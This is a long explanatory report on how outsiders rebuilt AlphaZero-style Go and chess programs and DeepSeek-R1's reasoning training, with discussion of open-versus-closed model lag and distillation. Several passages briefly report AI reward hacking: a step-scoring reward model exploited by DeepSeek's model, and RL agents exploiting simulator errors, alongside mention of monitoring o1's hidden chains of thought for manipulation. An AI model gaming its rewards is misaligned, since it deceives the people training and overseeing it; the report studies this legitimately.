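DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. *Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper on 19 October 2017 but had received it on 7 April, according to the journal's dates as copied in a forum thread, *AlphaGo second paper released*. DeepMind therefore had the method at least six months before outsiders could read about it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a preprint from December 2017, introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Science* published the final version a year later.

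Both programs improve by repeating one cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times per move in training. Each time, it follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, asks the network to evaluate that position, and updates its opinion of the moves that led there.
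3. The program chooses among the moves it explored most and records how often it explored each one.
4. When the game ends, the program labels every position with the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner and to favor the moves that the search favored.
6. The improved network plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero first had to win at least 55% of 400 test games against its predecessor, a check that AlphaZero dropped.

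The cycle works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first impression. If v is the network's prediction of the winner, z the actual result, p(m) the network's probability for move m, and π(m) the share of the search spent on it, then training reduces

(v − z)² − Σ π(m) log p(m)

plus a small penalty for large weights. The network learns to guess at once what previously took 1,600 explorations, and the next search starts from a better guess.

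During the search, the program has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

V + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

V is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors less-tried moves. Suppose the program has explored 100 times from a position. Move A has V = 0.55, P = 0.5 and N = 80, and move B has V = 0.50, P = 0.2 and N = 10. If c is 1.5, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.77, so the program explores B next. If c is 0.1, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.52, so the program explores A again.

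DeepMind's papers gave this formula. They didn't give c, according to the Facebook researchers who rebuilt the system.

### Three rebuilds

The table compares the three best-documented rebuilds in Go. A GPU-year is the work one graphics processor does in a year.

| | Leela Zero | ELF OpenGo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Volunteers led by Gian-Carlo Pascutto | Facebook | David Wu, Jane Street |
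| First public version | October 2017 | May 2018 | February 2019 |
| Time since the AlphaGo Zero paper | 6 days | 6½ months | 16 months |
| Computing power | Volunteers' computers, over several years | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks (74 GPU-years) | About 27 GPUs for 19 days (1.4 GPU-years) |
| Strength | Superhuman; later versions surpassed ELF OpenGo | Won 20–0 against top professionals | Won 60–64% of games against ELF OpenGo |
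| Main gaps to fill | How many machines DeepMind had used | Search constants and some training settings | Few, because two open rebuilds already existed |

The first public version of Leela Zero contained a program but no strong network, so its six days aren't comparable with the other two times.

#### Leela Zero

Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written chess and Go programs, reconstructed AlphaGo Zero's network within about a day of the paper's publication. In a mailing-list message signed GCP, he called the training procedure "not very complicated at all". The real problem was computing power. In *Zero performance*, Pascutto (2017) expected 10 to 80 people to join a shared effort, which would take 170 years with 10 people or 20 years with 80. He hoped someone would find a mistake in his arithmetic. He couldn't check his estimate against DeepMind's figures because the company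 hadn't disclosed how many machines had played the training games. Another subscriber, David, wanted only a commercial program that played like a strong amateur, and expected to need two GPUs and about six months.

Leela Zero's documentation describes the program as "fairly faithful" to the AlphaGo Zero paper and gives an estimate of 1,700 years for recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights on ordinary hardware. Volunteers shared the work by installing a program that played games in the background and sent them to a central server. Starting with small networks greatly reduced the computation needed in the early stages. The developers also corrected a flaw in DeepMind's design that made it slightly easier for the network to detect the edge of the board when playing black.

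KataGo's developer later noted that bugs also slowed Leela Zero's learning for the first 10 to 15% of the project. Any group that rewrites a complicated program will probably introduce some mistakes like these, and the volunteers could have compared their code with DeepMind's if it had been published.

#### ELF OpenGo

Facebook had the hardware that the volunteers lacked. Its lead researcher, Tian, summed up DeepMind's releases in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". Facebook published its own code and a trained model on 2 May 2018.

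Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, listed the details they couldn't find in DeepMind's papers. These included two search constants, c and the "virtual loss", which stops parallel searches from crowding into the same line of play. AlphaZero's paper didn't specify how many recent games to keep for training, so the ELF team used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000. They tried several values of c in short training runs and got the best results with 1.5. They set the virtual loss to 1, and the same network with a value of 0.1 won only 22% of its games against that version. A value of 0.5 did as well as 1, so outsiders didn't need DeepMind's exact number, but a bad guess would have made a good network look weak.

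Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four professionals ranked between 3rd and 30th in the world. It used one GPU and 50 seconds a move, while the humans had unlimited time. It also beat the strongest Leela Zero network of April 2018 by 980 games to 18.

The Facebook team couldn't reproduce its own network that beat the professionals either, because it had changed the code during training. It trained another from scratch, which reached superhuman strength in nine days and eventually won 60% of its games against the first. The team released the second network with its code and full training record.

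Facebook AI Research (2019) acknowledged that most researchers still couldn't repeat the training because they lacked the computing power. It therefore also released 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks. Playing those games had taken more computing power than any other part of the work, so researchers with ordinary budgets could now study how the system learned. Tian and colleagues had used the same data to examine "ladders", a simple capturing pattern that human beginners learn from a few examples. Their network improved at ladders but never mastered them. Tian concluded that it remained strong mainly by avoiding them.

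#### KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed that much of this computing power was unnecessary. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained a program called KataGo on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo still started from random play, without human games, and after 19 days it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both explored the same number of positions. It did slightly better when both had the same amount of time.

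Wu tested his changes by removing one at a time and measuring how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Change | Speedup |
|---|---:|
| Search deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest | 1.37 |
| Make the search try unlikely moves, then remove the failures from the training data | 1.25 |
| Let the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 |
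| Predict the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 |
| Add facts specific to Go, such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55 |

The fifth change shows why the original method was so slow. AlphaZero learns only from who won each game, so if it loses because it misjudged one corner, it needs many games to link the loss to that corner. KataGo also learns from who owned the corner at the end, so it can correct the mistake directly.

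The six speedups multiply to about 9.1, and the first four, which could also help in other games, multiply to about 3.6. ELF OpenGo took about 50 times as much computation to train as KataGo, so a factor of more than five remains unexplained. Wu suspected that his two-day tests understated the value of some changes, and that differences in engineering explained part of the rest. He couldn't check because he had no way to run AlphaZero or ELF OpenGo at full scale.

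Wu drew heavily on earlier open projects when he built KataGo. He adopted an idea from Darkforest, a Facebook program, which was to predict the opponent's reply. He took a way of handling unexplored moves from Leela Zero and another adjustment from SAI, a smaller rebuild of AlphaGo Zero. An informal experiment posted on Leela Zero's discussion page had suggested how deep the searches should be. Wu measured KataGo's progress by playing it against Leela Zero networks from different stages of training. DeepMind could have run the same experiments, but it had less reason to look for ways to save computation because it had thousands of Google's TPU chips available.

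Leela Zero's developers also used ELF OpenGo's networks to generate some of their training games, which probably helped Leela Zero overtake ELF OpenGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, because it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. By then, KataGo's networks had received more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 29 times as much as in Wu's original run. The attack showed that a program can beat the best human players and still have exploitable weaknesses, which would have been much harder to discover without access to such a program.

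### The same method in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a rebuild of AlphaZero for chess adapted from Leela Zero, started from the AlphaZero preprint, well before the *Science* article appeared. It came out in January 2018, beat its first human grandmaster in April, and won a cup competition for chess programs in February 2019. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) treats the rebuild as a model for checking results that companies won't fully disclose.

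AlphaZero's chess results needed checking more than its Go results did. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, but nobody outside the company could arrange a rematch. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela Chess Zero later matched AlphaZero's performance against the same version of Stockfish on comparable hardware. That supports DeepMind's claim about the method, though Leela's network in that test may have been larger than AlphaZero's.

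Tanksley and Wunsch argue that a successful rebuild is stronger evidence than a rerun of shared code. They have a point, because a rerun can repeat the original mistakes. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, likewise warns that shared code preserves methodological flaws. But outsiders can learn very little from a failed rebuild, since the fault may lie in the rebuild. If Leela Chess Zero had stayed weak, critics would have needed DeepMind's code to investigate whether DeepMind had exaggerated or the volunteers had made an error.

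### The cost of withholding the code

Outsiders waited six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper for a public program with code, a trained network and a winning record against top professionals. That was almost 13 months after *Nature* received the manuscript. Measured from publication, the AlphaFold 3 rebuilds took about as long, four to six months.

The duplicated work is harder to measure. ELF OpenGo's final training run used 74 GPU-years, or about 650,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.3 million, excluding salaries and the earlier network. By early 2019, Tian and colleagues could name nine other programs based on the same ideas, four of them open. Small projects repeated the work too. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019), a paper on extending the method to games with more than two players, started with a reimplementation because DeepMind hadn't released its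 code.

Not all of this duplication resulted from DeepMind's secrecy. Five of the nine programs were proprietary, and companies that sell Go software would probably have trained their own networks anyway. The *Multiplayer AlphaZero* team had access to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo but found them too specialized for experiments with other games. DeepMind's code, which ran on thousands of Google's own chips, might have been even less convenient. The trained weights would have helped outsiders more than the code. Anyone who obtained AlphaGo Zero's weights could have loaded them into Leela Zero and immediately had a superhuman player, according to the program's documentation.

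Rebuilding the programs also had benefits that a release might have reduced. People had to understand every part of the method, and some found better ways to do things. If DeepMind had released a superhuman network in 2017, fewer volunteers might have bothered to train another. But Wu's improvements drew on two open rebuilds, so earlier access to DeepMind's code could also have led to KataGo sooner. I think this second effect would probably have been larger, since people kept building stronger programs even after ELF OpenGo was publicly released.

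AlphaGo Zero was also unusually easy to rebuild. The rules of Go are free and provide a complete training environment. Tanksley and Wunsch think the original AlphaGo attracted no comparable effort partly because it needed hundreds of thousands of expert games, which were hard to obtain. Success was easy to recognize too, since a record of 980 wins and 18 losses clearly shows which program is stronger, while a 15% difference in a simulated robot's score may be noise.

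The method also tolerated mistakes. Tian's team found that it still worked to some extent with several parts missing or set incorrectly, and Leela Zero became superhuman despite its early bugs. PPO's results depended much more on details that its paper barely mentioned. Determined outsiders can reproduce a method this robust from a clear paper alone, but they can't know in advance whether a method is that robust.

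The rebuilds have since replaced the original for most practical purposes. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela and Tencent's PhoenixGo among the programs readers can download and study.

### DeepMind's other reinforcement learning papers in *Nature*

DeepMind hasn't always withheld its RL code. Its 2015 *Nature* paper described a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and the company released the source code for non-commercial use. University researchers could run and change the program, while companies that wanted to use it in a product had to write their own.

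A 2025 *Nature* paper described a system that discovers reinforcement learning algorithms by adjusting the learning rule until agents that use it learn well. DeepMind released code and the weights of the discovered rule under an open license. The weights were essential because the rule is a neural network, so a programmer can't rebuild it from a short formula, as they could the core of PPO.

The other paper described AlphaProof, which helped DeepMind reach a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combines a neural network with a search for proofs, much as AlphaZero combines one with a search for moves. DeepMind published pseudocode for AlphaProof but not the trained network. Outsiders can again test their own version reliably and for free, because the public proof checker Lean can verify any proof it finds. Outsiders have to supply the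 training problems and computing power themselves.

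## Reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepMind kept the code for its Go programs private, but its papers explained the method. OpenAI disclosed far less about o1, a language model it announced on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes a long "chain of thought", in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to do this with large-scale RL, but didn't describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training data.

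On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 in mathematics. It published R1's weights and a technical report on how the model was trained. A team from ByteDance and two universities followed the report's method, fell well short of DeepSeek's result, and worked out several fixes of its own. A peer-reviewed version of the report then appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025.

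### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, reports scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and OpenAI counted only the most common answer, the score rose to 83%. Two graphs show the score rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The graphs plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the computing power again.

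Competitors could use this information even without the method, because they now knew that RL could teach a language model to reason at length and that the gains hadn't leveled off. They still had to find out which kind of RL worked. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek describes two reasonable ideas that it tried and dropped. One was a second model that scored every step of an argument, but correct steps were hard to define and the main model learned to exploit the scores. The other was a search like AlphaZero's, which scaled badly because a half-written answer has far more possible continuations than a chess position.

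OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. It wanted to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation, so it couldn't train them to look acceptable, and it didn't want users to see the unfiltered text. It also cited "competitive advantage". A competitor can train its own model to imitate another model's outputs, which is called distillation.

DeepSeek later measured how useful such outputs can be for training other models. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of RL, and that copy scored 47% on AIME. Another copy scored 72.6% without RL, after being trained only to imitate about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared while building R1, most of them chains of thought. If OpenAI had shown o1's chains of thought, its rivals could have collected similar examples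 by asking o1 questions.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained by RL alone. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the revised version of the company's report, gives the procedure:

1. For each of the 32 questions in a training step, the model writes 16 answers. Its instructions tell it to reason first and then give a final answer.
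2. A program rewards each answer that is correct. It checks mathematics against a known solution and runs computer code on test cases. It gives a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer between the required markers.
3. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. It makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely.
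5. The updated model moves on to new questions. DeepSeek repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek's researchers had published it in early 2024, before o1. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the algorithm computes that answer's advantage as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

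Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. Counting only correctness, two rewards are 1 and six are 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Each correct answer has a larger effect because correct answers are rarer. If six of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +0.58 for a correct answer and −1.73 for a wrong one. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, no answer would be better than average and the model would learn nothing from the question.

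GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping, as PPO does. PPO usually also needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward a half-finished answer will receive. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's tests, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, but did considerably worse with one setting at the default value used in most public PPO programs. An outsider who tried the default could easily have concluded that PPO wasn't suitable for this kind of training.

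R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers became much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples. To make them, it kept correct answers from R1-Zero, and people and another model rewrote them in a conversational style.
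2. It ran RL as before, with an additional reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to answer many more questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran another 1,700 steps of RL. In the last 400, two further models also scored answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training raised the scores without making the answers better.

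Even experts can misread a written description like this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes the third stage as further training of the model from the second. According to DeepSeek's supplement, the company instead went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it, which anyone with the training code could have checked.

The four stages made little difference to the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%. They helped much more with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming contests, R1-Zero solved 59% of the medium problems and 17% of the hard ones, while R1 solved 83% and 34%.

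### What peer review added

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. R1's referees could download the model and test it, unlike AlphaFold 3's. They included Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. In response to their comments, DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model as humanlike and explained more about its training data, technical details and safety. The company's answers were published alongside the paper, so readers can see which doubts the referees raised.

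The supplement also gave a training cost for the first time, $294,000. DeepSeek calculated this from 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 41,000, and preparing examples the other 5,000.

Scientific American's subheading says DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000", which is misleading. That figure leaves out the roughly $6 million the company had already spent on the base model, about 20 times as much. It also leaves out salaries, abandoned experiments and trial runs with a smaller model on other chips. The figure is more useful as an estimate of what an outsider would pay to repeat the last part of the work, because anyone can download V3-Base for free, though the outsider would also need DeepSeek's training code and data.

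### What stayed closed, and the critics

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained to imitate R1, along with code for running the models and a sample of the data. It didn't release the training code or the full training data, so the model is only partly open. The paper is free to read, according to the Nature Asia press release *人工知能:DeepSeek-R1 AIモデルの背後にある科学* (2025), so it is open in the sense that concerned the signers of the 2018 pledge.

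*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose full critique appeared in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, objects most to the missing information about data. DeepSeek's main paper covers the training data in a single sentence. The supplement gives detailed counts, such as 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming contest problems, but says little about where most of them came from, how DeepSeek collected them or whether it had the right to use them. The critique also objects that the safety tests were static, while real attackers adapt, and that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible for harmful output. The objection about responsibility is less convincing as a criticism of a technical paper, since no experiment could answer it.

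DeepSeek's counts of its training questions are hard to reconcile. It reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions, and that this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The reasoning questions listed in the supplement add up to fewer than 90,000. Without the data, outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek used a different set for R1-Zero than for R1 or the description contains a mistake.

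Kambhampati welcomed the paper but disagreed with part of its interpretation. He said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the chains of thought may not show how the model reaches its answers. DeepSeek rewarded only the final result and the format, so the dead ends on the way to a correct answer earned as much credit as the useful steps. He thinks this training gives no reason to believe the model learned a sound process.

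DeepSeek's evidence for spontaneous reasoning is weaker than it first appears. In its paper, DeepSeek highlights an "aha moment" late in R1-Zero's training, when the model began using the word "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work. According to the supplement, the sharp rise came after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both scores and answer length jumped. The model may have used "wait" more often partly because it had more room to write. DeepSeek also acknowledges in the supplement that R1's vivid first-person style mainly reflects its engineers' choices.

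Kambhampati also pointed out that RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model already finds occasionally. DeepSeek's experience supports this. Its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed to improve AIME scores, and it succeeded only after switching to larger models. A group that followed the recipe with a weak base model could have failed for the same reason.

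His third concern was that a model may have memorized benchmark answers from the web. V3-Base's training text ran to July 2024, months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrased questions could have remained. However, memorized answers can't explain R1's improvement on China's 2024 national high school olympiad, which took place after the cutoff. R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model.

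### What ByteDance's team had to work out

*DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows how much a capable group could do with DeepSeek's January report on R1. It came out on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1. The team's first attempt at applying GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek's own RL had reached 47% with the same model. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and noted that other groups were having similar trouble.

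They then added five changes one after another.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---:|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| + Let unlikely choices become likely faster | 38 |
| + Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | **50** |
| DeepSeek's RL on the same base model | 47 |

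The program's reward was misleading because it punished answers that ran past the length limit even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The first change was to ignore overlong answers in training, which raised the score by six points. The third change brought back a milder penalty, which started at 16,384 tokens (fragments of words) and grew until the cutoff at 20,480.

The second change loosened PPO's clipping, which GRPO had inherited. With the usual limit of ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one update, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. This keeps unusual ideas rare, and in the team's early runs the answers to a question soon became almost identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2.

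DAPO's fourth change is to average the loss over all the tokens together. Plain GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learns too little from good long answers and isn't discouraged enough from rambling.

The last change follows from the formula for the advantage. Questions that the model always or never gets right contribute nothing, and the number it always gets right grows as it improves. The team kept drawing new questions until the batch contained only those with mixed results. This added eight points, more than any other change, though the gains depend on the order in which the team made the changes. The paper gives only one score for each version, so the single point from the fourth change could be noise. The team valued that change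 mainly because it made training more stable.

DeepSeek did not necessarily keep these five fixes secret, because it may have avoided the same problems in other ways. It allowed the 32-billion-parameter model up to 32,768 tokens per answer, so fewer answers would have hit the limit. The revised paper gives a clipping limit of ε = 10 for R1's first round of RL, which lets a choice become 11 times as likely before the algorithm stops rewarding it. DeepSeek warns there that too low a limit hurts performance, which would have been useful for the ByteDance team to know.

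DAPO's final score of 50% doesn't show that it is the better method, because its 17,000 training questions were all mathematics, while DeepSeek's run included programming and science. A model trained only on mathematics should do better on a mathematics exam. DAPO did reach its score in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. The team published its code and data, and other developers soon built DAPO's fixes into shared training software.

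The details missing from DeepSeek's report delayed ByteDance's team by eight weeks at most. But ByteDance is a large company with plenty of computing power, and its team could download a strong base model and build on an existing open training framework. A small university group would probably have needed longer.

### How long a withheld method stays ahead

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for the December 2024 version of o1. By this measure, DeepSeek caught up about four months after OpenAI first announced o1. OpenAI's actual lead was longer, because it had developed the method before announcing it. It was also selling its product for most of those four months. DeepSeek had the benefit of a public demonstration that the approach worked.

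More recent estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones by measuring how long ago a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

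Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag, 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity index from Epoch AI and placed the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The institute and Epoch AI tested different models in different ways, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag has grown.

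These numbers depend heavily on timing and on the choice of tests. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so an average over several months is more informative than the figure for one day. Benchmarks stop being useful once every good model does well on them, so SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, used different tests for different periods. For 2023 it chose tests of school mathematics, short programming tasks and general knowledge that challenged the best models of the time.

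Even a perfect measure of the lag between closed and open-weight models wouldn't show how long a method stays secret, because the models also differ in computing power and data. An open-weight developer can match a closed model's scores without learning what the closed lab did, and it may have secrets of its own. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its data in enough detail to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The comparison also leaves out models that the leading labs use internally but haven't released, so it understates their lead.

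### Copying, independent discovery or published work?

Soon after R1's release, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't included those answers deliberately. R1 may therefore have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek's denial is true.

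DeepSeek's best evidence comes from an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Alibaba released the model in August 2024, a month before o1 came out, so it can't have learned from o1's answers. After about 10,000 RL updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The experiment shows that RL can improve reasoning without examples from o1, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek trained R1, which scored far higher.

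Two outside experts found the denial believable. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Tunstall couldn't be certain, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications mean R1's scores can be explained without distillation, though they don't rule it out.

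Independent discovery is just as hard to separate from the influence of other people's work. DeepSeek had its own algorithm before o1 appeared. But the newsletter Interconnects credits the company with turning to reasoning models extremely quickly, and it might not have done so if OpenAI hadn't shown that they worked. ByteDance's team combined DeepSeek's published algorithm, Alibaba's published weights and its own fixes. Its result needed all three, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit.

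The dispute over distillation has since spread beyond R1. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's developer Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models' outputs to build competing ones. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

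The officials' defense doesn't contradict the accusation, since using a standard technique can still break a supplier's terms. DeepSeek's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because it covered only R1 and the agencies made their accusation 20 months after R1's release.

Raschka's figures can't settle the question either. Moonshot's model was 93 days behind and Amazon's was 177. Distillation may explain some of that difference, but the two companies also differ in their staff, their data and how large a model they wanted to build. Interconnects attributed the strength of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, to good work on familiar ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. That work could have included some distillation, because another model's answers are also data.

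A lab can protect its lead by withholding its papers if competitors catch up by reading them, but a lab that publishes nothing could still lose its lead if competitors use distillation, training their models on the outputs of the product it sells. To measure how much distillation contributed to a model, an outside team would have to remove the copied examples from the training data, retrain the model and see how much worse it became. DeepSeek hasn't released the data needed for this test, even for R1.

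## How published reinforcement learning methods reach shared software

Before outsiders can routinely use an RL method, they need environments to train in and software that includes it. Most published methods never reach shared training software, but one of ByteDance's fixes for GRPO did so within two days of publication.

### Gym and MuJoCo

An RL algorithm and its environment are separate programs, and researchers once had to write new code to connect each new pair. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, which gave environments a common set of commands. The algorithm calls "reset" to start an episode, then calls "step" with an action, which returns the new situation, the reward and whether the episode has ended. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) credits Gym with letting researchers test algorithms on many environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, without any integration work.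 Gym handled only one agent at a time, so researchers who wanted several agents to compete needed other software.

Gym let two groups be sure they were training on the same task, although random seeds and coding details could still produce very different scores. The nonprofit Farama Foundation now maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. The paper *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes added tools for customizing environments and making experiments reproducible.

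Many of Gym's robots, including HalfCheetah and Humanoid, ran in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Roboti LLC had developed it and sold licenses, according to The Robot Report. A group could therefore have Gym and an algorithm's full code and still need to buy a license to repeat an experiment. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made it free. *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) announced a compiled version and promised the code. DeepMind released all of the code in May 2022.

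RL researchers have a particular reason to want a simulator they can inspect, because agents exploit its mistakes. Tassa and colleagues point out that simulators built for games and films sometimes take shortcuts that an agent can quickly find and exploit, such as ignoring gyroscopic forces. Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022), in *Open-sourcing MuJoCo*, add that users can't modify commercial simulators, while academic ones suffer when their maintainers graduate. DeepMind could pay for maintenance, and its own robotics team already relied on MuJoCo, so it stood to benefit from other people's improvements.

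### Who shares environments for language models

Language models need different environments, such as a software project with a bug and tests that a correct fix should pass. Leading labs mostly build these themselves or buy them from startups. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter and described the market as "largely behind closed doors". Interviewees usually put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Labs build environments in-house partly to hide their training priorities. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

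Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A startup that could sell the same tasks to four or five labs would have to charge about that much for exclusivity to earn the same revenue, so the higher price doesn't show how much labs value secrecy.

Prime Intellect, a startup that sells computing power for AI, opened a public hub of environments as an alternative in August 2025. The company warned in *Environments Hub* (2025) that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. Later that year it released *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a model with more than 100 billion parameters, along with its training framework and the environments from the hub that it had used to train the model.

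By July 2026, Prime Intellect had made 23 public collections of tasks available through one interface. The company's *Scaling Agentic RL* counts about 365,000 tasks in programming, computer use through text commands, and web research. Universities and companies such as ByteDance, Huawei and Nebius made many of the collections. OpenAI, which started Gym, contributed only to benchmarks, including a set of 1,266 browsing questions.

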